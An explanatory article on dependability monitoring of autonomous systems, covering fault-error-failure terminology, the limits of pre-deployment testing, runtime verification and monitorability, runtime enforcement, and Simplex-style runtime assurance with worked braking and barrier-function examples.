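# Dependability monitoring of autonomous systems

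## What dependability monitoring is

Dependability monitoring is the practice of watching an autonomous system while it runs, to check that it does what its users want and nothing they do not want, and to correct or stop it when it fails to. The system may be a driverless car, a warehouse robot, an uncrewed aircraft or a software agent. A monitor is the component or person that observes the running system, compares it with a requirement, and gives a verdict or triggers a response. An old example is the automatic shutdown system of a nuclear power station, which halts the reactor when a safety parameter goes out of range. Autonomous systems need monitoring more because often nobody is at the controls to notice that something is wrong.

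An autonomous system here means a machine that chooses its own actions within a task, without a person directing each one. Rouff and Watkins (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Survey*, found no clear agreement among researchers on where automation ends and autonomy begins, and defined autonomy as the ability to reach a goal with little or no human input. The British defence laboratory Dstl, in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, applies the term only to systems that use artificial intelligence to determine their own course of action. The wider meaning suits monitoring better, because a machine that follows hand-written decision rules can also go wrong with nobody watching.

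In a hypothetical mission, an armed uncrewed aircraft and its uncrewed wingman patrol a coast while one operator on the ground supervises both. During the flight, the armed aircraft's satellite navigation receiver starts to fail, and its reported position drifts away from the true one. Radar shows the wingman two kilometres outside its assigned lane. Then the camera picks out a vehicle that resembles one on the mission's target list, parked near people who are probably civilians. All three events call for monitoring, but one monitor is unlikely to handle them all.

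### Dependability and its attributes

Jean-Claude Laprie, a computer scientist at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, chose the word "dependability" in the early 1980s as an umbrella term for work on reliability and fault tolerance. The standard reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), gives two definitions. The original one is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". A machine that has worked so far by luck does not qualify, because trust in it is not justified. The alternative definition gives a criterion for deciding whether a system is dependable, which is that it avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This definition allows for the fact that every system fails sometimes, but someone must decide what is acceptable.

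Avižienis and colleagues divide dependability into five attributes. For the patrol aircraft, availability means it is ready to fly when the coastguard needs it, and reliability means it keeps working throughout the patrol. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper changes to the system, such as corrupted map data. Maintainability is how easily the ground crew can repair and modify the aircraft. Security overlaps with these attributes and adds confidentiality. The attributes can conflict, as when keeping the aircraft in its hangar makes it safer but unavailable.

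That conflict reflects two ways of being undependable. A system can fail to do what its users want, or it can do something they do not want. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) sets out two separate conditions for a trustworthy system: when correctly employed, it dependably does its intended job well, and it dependably does nothing undesirable. A patrol aircraft that turns for home at every doubtful reading will avoid hitting fishing boats but will also fail to find smugglers. Any monitor that can intervene affects the balance between these two failures, so its designers have to count the missions it spoils as well as the accidents it prevents. The two failures also become apparent in different ways. A forbidden act happens at a definite moment, whereas a system that has not yet done its job might still do it. Logicians distinguish safety properties from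 liveness properties on roughly this ground.

### From fault to error to failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect causes, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that someone outside can see. Suppose the aircraft's receiver has a cracked solder joint, which is a fault. On the warm runway the joint still conducts, so the fault is dormant. In the cold at altitude the crack opens, and a wrong position enters the navigation computer. That wrong position is the error. The flight software steers by it and takes the aircraft out of its patrol area, which is the failure.

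Many errors never cause a failure. The computer may overwrite a bad value before anything uses it, or a spare component may take over from the broken one. Avižienis and colleagues stress that the chain from fault to error to failure also repeats from one level to the next, because the failure of a part is a fault in whatever contains it. The receiver's failure is a fault in the aircraft, and the aircraft's failure is a fault in the patrol.

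A monitor is most useful in the interval between error and failure. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the classical vocabulary to machine learning with a model of four states: working correctly, in error, failed safely and failed unsafely. Fault tolerance returns a system from error to correct working. If that does not succeed, failure management tries to make the system fail safely, as when a faulty train stops. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers have to prepare a safe failure in advance, such as a holding pattern or a route home that needs no satellite navigation.

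The specification, the written statement of required behaviour, can itself contain a fault. If it omits something or gets something wrong, a system may comply with every line of it and still do something its users find unacceptable. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure of the system. They accept that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from the damage, and may then dispute whether it was one. A monitor that checks behaviour against the same faulty specification will not detect the failure.

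### Why testing before use does not suffice

Testing a system before deployment cannot replace monitoring when safety standards are very high, because the tests would take too long. Civil aviation requires that catastrophic failures occur no more than about once in a billion (10⁹) flying hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers would have to run the system for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to support the aviation figure by testing alone. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, this would take more than a century.

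Airliners still get certified because engineers examine their design and construction closely enough to be confident that few or no faults remain. This prior confidence lets them conclude more from each hour of testing. By the calculation Bloomfield and Rushby use, engineers who are 95% confident that a system has no faults can, after *n* hours without failure, expect about 10*n* more. Nobody can examine a trained neural network in this way, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted on examples, and inspecting the weights does not reveal what the network will do in a new case. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose monitoring the system as it runs. Even when engineers cannot show that a property holds in all circumstances, a monitor can check that it holds in the circumstances the system actually meets.

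The billion-hour argument is weaker when the stakes are lower. A small survey drone over open sea might need a failure rate of only one in a thousand hours, which a test programme can demonstrate. But the tests must also be a random sample of the conditions of real use, which is difficult to achieve for autonomous systems. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) argues that normal testing cannot cover every situation in which such a system might have to decide, and that for this purpose the environment "might as well be an adversary". Even a test that exposes a failure may reveal little about its cause. If a vehicle hits a tree, its sensors may have missed the tree, its software may have mistaken the tree for something else, it may have lacked the information that trees are solid, it may have planned a bad path, or it may have hit the tree to avoid something worse. Each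 cause needs a different repair, and only instruments that record the vehicle's internal steps can tell them apart.

Official guidance has moved the same way. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists runtime assurance as a test method, alongside continuous and adversarial testing. Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it runs, with the authority to replace or alter unsafe commands.

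Another way to shrink the problem is to limit where the machine may work. Its operating domain is the set of conditions that its designers built it for and that an authority permits it to operate in. Driving on a motorway is easier than driving in a city, so a car may have permission to operate on motorways but not in cities. Tate compares this to a driving licence, which entitles its holder to drive a car but not a heavy lorry. The limit helps only if something detects when the machine has crossed it. For the patrol aircraft, wind speed and distance from shore are easy to measure, but it is much harder to detect that the boats below are of a kind absent from the training images.

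### The monitoring cycle

A monitor repeats the same few steps for as long as the system runs, starting with observation. In the patrol aircraft, it might read the position from the satellite receiver once a second, along with a second estimate from the inertial unit, which calculates position from the aircraft's accelerations and turns. The monitor needs the second source because it cannot detect a fault in a reading from that reading alone. Without an independent source, it cannot make this check. Bloomfield and Rushby give perception as the main case where such a source may be missing. If a camera system labels a vehicle as an army truck, there may be nothing else on board to compare the label with.

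The monitor then checks what it observes against a specification, for instance that the two position estimates must agree to within 100 metres. Engineers often choose a stricter and simpler condition than the one they care about. For example, a driverless car must not hit pedestrians, but its monitor can also check that it stays at least a metre away from them. Frequent breaches of that distance may indicate a dirty sensor well before anyone gets hurt.

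The comparison can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, and a missed detection is a failure to warn of a real fault. Tightening the 100-metre limit to 20 will catch a drifting receiver earlier but raise more false alarms. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose the receiver fails once in 1,000 flying hours, and the monitor checks it every second with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time. In 1,000 hours the monitor makes 3.6 million checks, so it will raise between three and four false alarms for each real fault. Even if it catches every fault, nearly four in five of its alarms will be false.

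How a monitor responds to a problem depends on how much authority it has. It can warn the operator, or hand control to the operator or to a backup controller, a simpler program that engineers have been able to verify more fully. It can also restrict the aircraft, for example by disabling its weapons while its position is in doubt, or end the mission. Many false alarms are tolerable only if the response is mild. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency system detects only an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard, endangering whoever is driving behind.

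Finally, the monitor records what it observed, what verdict it gave and what followed. Investigators can use the record to reconstruct an accident, but its more routine use is in finding and repairing faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which doing so improves long-run safety significantly, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some of the repairs are imperfect. The records also supply evidence for an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

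### Health, teammates, and law and morality

The failing receiver is a problem for health monitoring, which means detecting and diagnosing faults in a system's own hardware, software and learned components. The information is on board and the standard is physical, since the receiver's reported position is either close to the aircraft's true position or not. Diagnosis can still be difficult. When the receiver and the inertial unit disagree, a third source, such as a camera image of the coastline, may be needed to show which is wrong. Adding sensors also does little to protect against a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several components at once, as when jamming the signal makes two satellite receivers fail together.

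Teammate monitoring means that one member of a team, human or machine, checks whether another is performing as expected. The monitor needs the plan as well as the position, because the team members agree on what is expected and that agreement can change during the flight. The stray wingman may have a fault, or it may be avoiding a storm or following an order that the first aircraft never received. The error may also lie in the first aircraft. Its radar gives the wingman's position only relative to itself, so if it has its own position wrong by two kilometres, a wingman flying exactly in its lane will appear to have left it.

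The operator is also a teammate, whose job is to watch both aircraft. Tate's third condition for a trustworthy system is that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. His example is a car that requires its driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom. According to Tate, such a car cannot be trustworthy, however well its software performs, because people are very bad at monitoring a task in which they have no active part.

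When the vehicle is near the civilians, firing may be wrong even if every component is working and both aircraft are on course. A legal check tests an intended or completed action against a legal rule, and a moral check tests it against a moral principle. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Much of the information needed to judge this is not on the aircraft, such as who the people are, whether they are about to leave, and what destroying the vehicle would achieve. Unlike a tolerance in metres, "excessive" has no numerical definition, and competent lawyers can disagree about what counts as excessive. Moral principles are even harder to write as a specification, because people disagree about which ones apply, and some would forbid an attack that the law allows. The navigation software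 can correct a wrong position a few seconds later, but nobody can undo a strike, so the legal or moral check has to come first.

### What the evidence can show

Researchers use several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others, to support claims that a monitor works. A mathematical proof covers every case within its model, including those nobody thought to test, but it doesn't show that the real system behaves like the model. Benchmarks are fixed collections of recorded or simulated cases with known answers. They let researchers count false alarms and missed detections and compare methods, but only for the faults in the collection. Trials on physical robots include noisy sensors, worn motors and dropped radio messages, but usually have too few runs to reveal anything about rare failures.

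Experiments with people show how operators respond to warnings and when they come to rely on a machine, but people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently from people at work. Tate describes AI aids for reading medical images that improved doctors' detection of cancer in controlled studies but raised costs in clinical practice without improving detection. A service record avoids that problem because the conditions are real. However, it accumulates slowly, and after each software update it is unclear how much the earlier hours still count. Accident investigations give the most detail about how a particular failure happened, including what the monitor did and how people reacted, but they start from cases that ended badly and so cannot show how often the same monitor prevented an accident.

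## What a monitor can decide in principle

Before building a monitor, designers can work out mathematically whether any monitor could check a given requirement. No monitor can check some requirements, however good its sensors and software are. The field that studies this is runtime verification, which means checking a running system against a formal requirement. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) contrasts it with model checking, in which a program explores every behaviour of a model of the system in advance. Runtime verification examines only the behaviour that occurs, so it also works for systems that nobody can model reliably.

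The monitor's input is a trace, a list of events in the order they happen, such as "took off", "asked for permission" and "received an answer". After each event the monitor gives one of three verdicts. "True" means the run will satisfy the requirement whatever happens next, "false" means it will violate the requirement whatever happens next, and "not yet known" covers all other cases. Because "true" and "false" hold for every possible continuation, the monitor never has to withdraw them. In the theory a run is endless, since a control program has no natural last step, but the monitor's input is always the finite part so far.

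### Safety, co-safety and liveness

Researchers often write requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". This section needs only three of them. "Always *p*" means that *p* holds now and at every later step. "Eventually *p*" means that *p* holds now or at some later step. "*p* until *q*" means that *q* holds at some step and *p* holds at every step before it. Operators can be nested. For example, "always (if request, then eventually answer)" means that every request eventually gets an answer.

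A requirement is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which every continuation also violates the requirement. For example, "the patrol aircraft always stays inside its area" is a safety property. The monitor can output "false" as soon as the aircraft crosses the boundary, but it can never output "true", because the aircraft might still leave later.

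Every infinite trace that satisfies a co-safety property has a finite beginning that guarantees the property holds, whatever happens next. "The aircraft eventually lands" is an example, and the monitor can output "true" at touchdown.

A property is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. A monitor can therefore never output "false" for a liveness property, but it can output "true" for one that is also a co-safety property. For example, "the aircraft eventually lands" is both, so a monitor can confirm it when the aircraft lands, but can't establish during the flight that the aircraft will never land. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, likewise note that a monitor can confirm that a system eventually reaches a good state, since observation can stop once it does.

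Many useful requirements mix the classes. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". A monitor can output "false" when a failure occurs. It can't output "true" after a success, because a failure may follow, and it can't detect a run in which success never comes.

| Requirement | Class | Can the verdict be "true"? | Can the verdict be "false"? |
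|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft always stays in its area | safety | no | yes |
| The aircraft eventually lands | co-safety and liveness | yes | no |
| The weapon stays locked until the operator authorises an attack | co-safety | yes | yes |
| Failure never occurs and success eventually does | neither safety nor co-safety | no | yes |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | liveness | no | no |
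| Every request gets an answer within five seconds | safety | no | yes |

### A requirement that never gets a verdict

Suppose the patrol aircraft has to ask its operator for permission before it follows a boat, and the requirement is that every request eventually gets an answer. If a request has gone unanswered for an hour, the monitor can't output "false", because the answer may still arrive. If the operator has answered all twenty requests so far, the monitor can't output "true" either, because the next one may never be answered.

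Amjad and colleagues argue that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for this property. Any finite trace can be continued with only requests, so that the whole trace violates the property, or with only answers, so that the whole trace satisfies it. The monitor's verdict is therefore always "not yet known".

Adding a deadline solves this by turning the requirement into a safety property. If every request must get an answer within five seconds, an unanswered request violates the requirement once the five seconds are up, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the same change for access to a shared computer resource, replacing "nobody waits for ever", which is not a safety property, with "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum", which is. The logic does not determine the deadline, so someone has to choose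 it. For the patrol aircraft, it might depend on how long a boat stays in camera range.

The new requirement is violated when no event arrives. Bollig points out that a monitor which changes state only when a new event arrives cannot react to the absence of events. The monitor for this requirement therefore needs its own clock, with a timeout that fires when nothing has happened.

Even without a deadline, the monitor can confirm "the request made at 14:02 eventually gets an answer" when the answer comes, because this is a co-safety property. An operator could therefore have a correct list of answered and outstanding requests, although no monitor could decide whether every request eventually gets an answer.

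### Monitorable and partly monitorable requirements

Bollig defines a requirement as monitorable if, after every finite trace, some finite continuation would lead to a verdict of "true" or "false". All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. However, the monitor may never reach a verdict. For example, if an aircraft is required to stay in its area and never leaves it, the monitor will output "not yet known" for as long as it runs.

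Other researchers define "monitorable" differently, and Aceto and colleagues found no generally accepted definition. They rank the definitions by what each one guarantees about the monitor. The weakest guarantee is soundness, meaning that the monitor's verdicts never contradict the requirement. Every requirement is monitorable in this sense, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound. They argue that a useful monitor must also reach a verdict on at least one trace. A stronger guarantee is that a verdict always remains possible, and a still stronger one is that the monitor detects every violation, or every success. Calling a requirement "monitorable" therefore means little without saying which guarantee is meant.

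Tool builders usually reject requirements for which the monitor can reach a point where no verdict is possible. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, reply that this excludes requirements that a monitor can check on some runs. In an example adapted from theirs, an aircraft must either start in delivery mode and eventually drop its package, or start in relay mode and keep reporting its position forever. If it starts in delivery mode, the monitor can output "true" when the package drops. If it starts in some third mode, the monitor can output "false" at once. Only if it starts in relay mode can the monitor never reach a verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso propose that the monitor should detect this and switch itself off, which frees memory and processing power. They apply the idea to a rover that inspects a nuclear facility, where a partial monitor checks that the rover does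 not stay in areas of high radiation.

Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) show in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* that every requirement has a closest safety property that is more permissive than it. A monitor for that property gives "false" on exactly the same traces as a monitor for the original requirement. Every requirement also has a closest co-safety property that is stricter than it, and a monitor for that property gives "true" on exactly the same traces as a monitor for the original requirement. Engineers who run both monitors together get every verdict that the original requirement allows, plus a signal when no further verdict is possible.

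The method recovers verdicts that a tool would have discarded, but it can't create new ones. The requirement "every request eventually gets an answer" has no verdicts to recover, so the combined monitor can only report at the start that it will never reach a verdict. Engineers who care about that requirement still need the deadline.

### From detecting to enforcing

A monitor with enough authority can prevent a violation instead of reporting it. Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if its only power is to halt a program that is about to take a forbidden step. Firewalls and many operating system protections work this way. One of his policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state.

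Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes a single run, so it can't enforce a policy that depends on comparing runs, such as a ban on letting outsiders infer a secret from the program's behaviour. It can't predict whether the program will reach later steps that would put things right, so it must stop any run that is unacceptable so far. It must also reject a bad run after a finite time. A policy that fits all these conditions is a safety property.

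Not every safety property can be enforced by halting the system. The five-second deadline is a safety property, but a monitor cannot stop time, and halting the aircraft does not produce an answer before the deadline passes. Halting must also be acceptable, and for an aircraft in flight it is not. Schneider regards replacing a forbidden step with a permitted one as not materially different from halting. Replacement is closer to what happens on an aircraft, but showing that a safe replacement always exists requires a proof about how the aircraft moves.

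*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) also lets the monitor suppress an action while the program continues, and insert an action that the program did not take. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by the same researchers, proves that such monitors can enforce every reasonable property in a class called infinite renewal. A property belongs to this class if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite prefixes satisfy it. The class contains every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

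Suppose a software agent buys supplies and must write a log entry after each purchase. If a monitor can only halt the agent, the agent may crash after the monitor allows a purchase but before the entry is written. A monitor that can suppress actions holds the purchase back, lets the agent continue as if the purchase had gone through, and releases the purchase and the entry together once the agent has written the entry. Each completed pair is one of the acceptable states required by the definition.

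With insertion, a monitor can enforce some requirements that it cannot check. No monitor can ever determine whether every request for permission eventually gets an answer, but one with the authority to insert a refusal after four seconds can make sure that it does. The refusal would also meet the five-second deadline.

### What partial control removes

The log example works only if the monitor can fake the purchase convincingly. If the agent waits for the seller's confirmation before it writes the log entry, the monitor would have to invent the confirmation. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes a similar warning from Ligatti and colleagues that a monitor can't pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should never have sent it.

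Khoury and Hallé therefore sort actions by what the monitor can do about them. The monitor can both insert and suppress some actions, such as opening a file. It can insert a delay before a program handles a request, but it can't remove a delay that has already occurred. It can stop a program from decrypting a file but may lack the key needed to decrypt it. It can only observe other events, which for the patrol aircraft include gusts of wind, the wingman's movements and the passing of time.

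Each action the monitor loses control over can shrink the set of requirements it can enforce. For instance, it can enforce the ban on sending after reading only if it can block every kind of sending. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only the trivial requirement that no run could violate. Before writing any code, an engineer can check whether a requirement is enforceable by listing the events that would complete a violation and determining whether the monitor can stop each one.

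A large set of enforceable requirements can result from a loose definition of enforcement. Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcing monitor to be sound, which here means that everything it lets through obeys the requirement, and transparent, which means that it leaves acceptable runs essentially unchanged. Khoury and Hallé show that when the standard for transparency is loose, a monitor that may delete any action can "enforce" every reasonable property by letting nothing through. They argue for a stricter definition, under which a monitor should remove only the actions that violate the requirement and preserve the rest.

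### Hidden, noisy and late events

So far the monitor has received every event correctly and at once. Real monitors don't, and Bollig handles missing information with a single rule. The monitor may draw a conclusion only if it is true in every possible run that matches the observations. One of the examples in the notes concerns a fault that the monitor can't observe directly, and whether the monitor can infer the fault depends on what follows it:

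- If a warning signal always appears two steps later, the monitor detects every fault after a fixed delay.
- If faulty and healthy runs look the same from outside, it never detects the fault.
- If the fault interrupts a regular signal for one step, a monitor that counts steps can detect the gap.
- If a warning is certain to come but may take arbitrarily long, the monitor detects every fault in the end, but engineers can't promise any deadline.

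The last case would satisfy a requirement that the monitor eventually detects every fault, but an aircraft with a failing receiver could hit a ship before the monitor detects the failure. Engineers can check in advance for a stronger guarantee. Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide, from a model of the system that includes clocks, whether every fault becomes detectable within a given time.

All of this depends on the model, which specifies the possible runs. A good model can even allow verdicts that would be impossible without one. For example, if the model rules out any error after a certain signal, a monitor that receives the signal can output "true" for "no error ever occurs". But if the real system can fail after the signal, the verdict is wrong, and the monitor's reasoning will not reveal the mistake.

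The same rule applies to noisy readings when the error has a known limit. Suppose the aircraft's position readings are accurate to within 30 metres. If a reading puts the aircraft 20 metres inside the boundary, its true position may be on either side, so the verdict has to be "not yet known". The designers can set the alarm to sound 30 metres inside the boundary, to catch every crossing, or 30 metres outside it, to avoid false alarms. If the error has no limit, as when someone jams or fakes the satellite signal, no single reading can prove which side of the boundary the aircraft is on, and the monitor can at best estimate the probability of a violation.

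Delays also weaken the deadline for answers. If the deadline is five seconds and a time-stamped answer can take up to two seconds to reach the monitor, the monitor has to wait seven seconds after a request before it outputs "false". If the delay has no limit, an answer sent on time may still be on its way, so the monitor can never output "false", just as if there were no deadline. Lost messages are just as bad, because the monitor cannot tell a lost answer from one the operator never sent. A design that relies on deadlines therefore needs either a radio link with known delays or a monitor placed where the answers arrive.

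### The specification gap

Even with perfect information and full control, a monitor cannot make up for a faulty specification. For example, the automatic refusal after four seconds satisfies "every request gets an answer within five seconds" on every flight, even if the operator has fallen asleep. The people who asked for the requirement presumably wanted a human decision, but an automatic refusal also counts as an "answer".

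Some of the difference is unavoidable, because the monitor's vocabulary is limited. Schneider observed that policies written in terms of an operating system's files and permissions often only approximate what people want. If designers choose a stricter rule for safety, it also forbids some acceptable behaviour. On an autonomous system, software must also turn sensor data into events before the monitor can check them. If the image classifier labels a fishing boat as a patrol boat, a monitor whose logic is correct will still apply the rules for patrol boats.

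Mistakes can also come from a requirement's temporal operators. "The weapon stays locked until the operator authorises an attack" has two faults under the usual definition of "until", which Amjad and colleagues also use. First, the authorisation has to come at some point, so a patrol on which the operator rightly never authorises anything would not satisfy the requirement. Second, the monitor outputs "true" permanently once the first authorisation arrives, so the aircraft could fire at a second target without authorisation. A better version would require that, whenever the aircraft fires, the operator has authorised that target since the previous shot.

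Amjad and colleagues checked all the definitions and proofs in their paper with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof. That leaves very little room for error in the theory. A proof assistant cannot check whether a formula expresses what its author wanted, because there is no second formal statement to compare it with. Lawyers who try to formalise a legal rule may not even agree on what the rule requires. Designers can instead run the monitor on example flights, including uneventful ones, and ask the people who wanted the requirement whether they agree with the verdicts.

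## Proofs that runtime assurance keeps a system safe

For some machines, engineers can prove that a monitor will always have a safe command available to replace a dangerous one. The proof requires a model of how the machine moves and a way to bring it to safety, but no knowledge of the software that normally controls the machine, so that software can be an unverified neural network.

### The Simplex architecture

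Many of these designs follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. A main controller performs the system's task and can be as complex as its designers like. A verified backup controller does something simpler, such as stopping a car. At every step, a decision module selects which controller's command reaches the motors and brakes. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trace the design to the practical problem of testing a new, complex controller on a safety-critical system without endangering the system.

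Separating the two controllers also makes verification easier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that the safety proof does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A carmaker, for example, could update its driving software every month and keep the same proof. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. If a car's main controller were usually wrong, for instance, the car would spend most of its time stopped.

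### Safe and recoverable states

The proof is about the system's state, the numbers that determine its motion, such as position and speed. The safe set contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. The recoverable set is the smaller set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system in the safe set forever. (Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the "constraint set" and the recoverable set the "safe set".) In one of their examples, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. A wingman just outside 30 metres is in the safe set, but if it is closing too fast to turn away, it is not in the recoverable set.

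We can calculate the recoverable set for a vehicle driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels 2 metres before it starts to slow down. Braking at 5 m/s² from a speed *v* takes *v*²/(2 × 5) metres, which is another 10 metres, so the vehicle needs 12 metres to stop. At 11 metres from the obstacle, it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. At 5 m/s it would need only 3.5 metres, so the monitor has to check speed and distance together.

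The proof that a Simplex system stays safe has five steps:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the main controller's command would lead to.
3. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through, and the system's next state is recoverable.
4. If it is not, the backup controller acts instead. Since it can keep the system safe for ever from the current state, it can also do so from the state that follows, so the next state is again recoverable.
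5. The next state is therefore recoverable in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

Whatever the main controller does, the system never leaves the set of recoverable states. Mathematicians call such a set "invariant". Every recoverable state is also safe, so the system never breaks the rule.

The prediction in step 2 matters because time passes between checks. Suppose the decision module checks ten times a second, and the vehicle is 12.5 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s. That state is recoverable, but by the next check the vehicle will be 11.5 metres away, which is too late. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out of their monitor for a balancing pendulum. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires it, but their processor had little time to spare and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Their evidence that the pendulum is safe therefore comes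 from testing rather than a complete proof.

### Computing the recoverable set in advance

An explicit monitor uses a recoverable set that engineers have computed beforehand and stored as a formula. Nesti and colleagues used one on a pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm while a neural network keeps it upright. The pendulum's state consists of two angles and two rotation speeds. The researchers fitted an ellipsoid inside the set of states from which the backup controller can rebalance the pole. In less than half a microsecond, the monitor computes a number that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. When someone pushed the pole hard and the network began to lose control, the monitor switched to the backup controller, which restored the balance.

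Nobody knows the exact recoverable set of this pendulum, so the ellipsoid has to be an underestimate. To check this, the researchers simulated states on the ellipsoid's surface while varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5%, and the backup controller recovered from every one. They note that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

Underestimating the set is safe, but it makes the monitor intervene when it doesn't need to. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the usual methods of computing such sets scale badly to systems with many variables and can greatly underestimate the largest achievable set.

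### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

At each step, an implicit monitor simulates what would happen if the main controller's command took effect and the backup controller then took over. It does this instead of storing a formula for the whole recoverable set. The simulation has to stop, so it must end in a state where the system can remain indefinitely, such as a parked car, an aircraft circling at a safe height, or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, is an implicit monitor.

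Simulation adapts well to changing surroundings because engineers only have to update the simulation, not recompute the whole set. However, its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. If the model includes uncertainty, such as gusts of wind, the monitor has to simulate every state the system might reach, and it rounds this collection of states outwards at each step to keep the calculation manageable. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), the rounding accumulates until the monitor intervenes too early, and the calculation may not finish before the next command is due.

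*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that handles late calculations by storing plans. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the main controller's next command and ends in a permanently safe state. The decision module simulates the sequence to check that it is safe. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence that passed. The module always has a checked plan, so the system stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. Engineers no longer have to verify the backup controller, but the decision module and its model must be correct.

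A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, about transparency. If the main controller only gives commands from which recovery is possible, and the backup controller and decision module are ideal, the main controller stays in control throughout. In a simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft had to cross a circle at the same time. Neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the new design the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern resembling a roundabout.

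### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Switching is abrupt because the decision module lets the vehicle drive at full speed to the edge of the recoverable set, then brakes as hard as possible. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to the main controller's command that keeps the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a formula *h* that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its edge. For the braking vehicle, if we ignore the 0.2-second delay, a suitable formula is

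*h* = 10*d* − *v*²

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle and *v* is the speed. It is zero when the vehicle has exactly enough room to stop at 5 m/s². The filter then requires that

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*

where *k* is a positive number that the designers choose. Far from the edge, *h* is large and may fall quickly. On the edge, *h* is zero and may not fall at all, so the vehicle never leaves the recoverable set.

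To apply the condition, the filter works out how a command would change *h*. If the commanded acceleration is *u*, with braking counted as negative, *h* changes at a rate of −10*v* − 2*vu*. The condition becomes *u* ≤ *kh*/(2*v*) − 5. With *k* = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, it gives these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 200 | 5 m/s² |
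| 20 m | 100 | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 14 m | 40 | −3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

At 14 metres, if the main controller commands a constant speed, the filter makes the vehicle brake at 3 m/s² instead. If the main controller is already braking at 4 m/s², the filter does not change the command. Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the recoverable set, so the filter always has at least one command available.

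When a command has several parts, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Among the commands that the machine can carry out and that satisfy the condition, it finds the one with the smallest squared difference from the main controller's command. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Jäger and colleagues object that many systems do not meet this requirement. Filters for those systems have to solve a harder problem, and engineers struggle to guarantee that the solver will finish in time.

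Finding *h* can also be difficult. If *h* depended only on distance, the filter could not determine which command to allow for the braking vehicle, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. Jäger and colleagues describe finding a valid *h* for nonlinear systems with limited actuators as an open problem.

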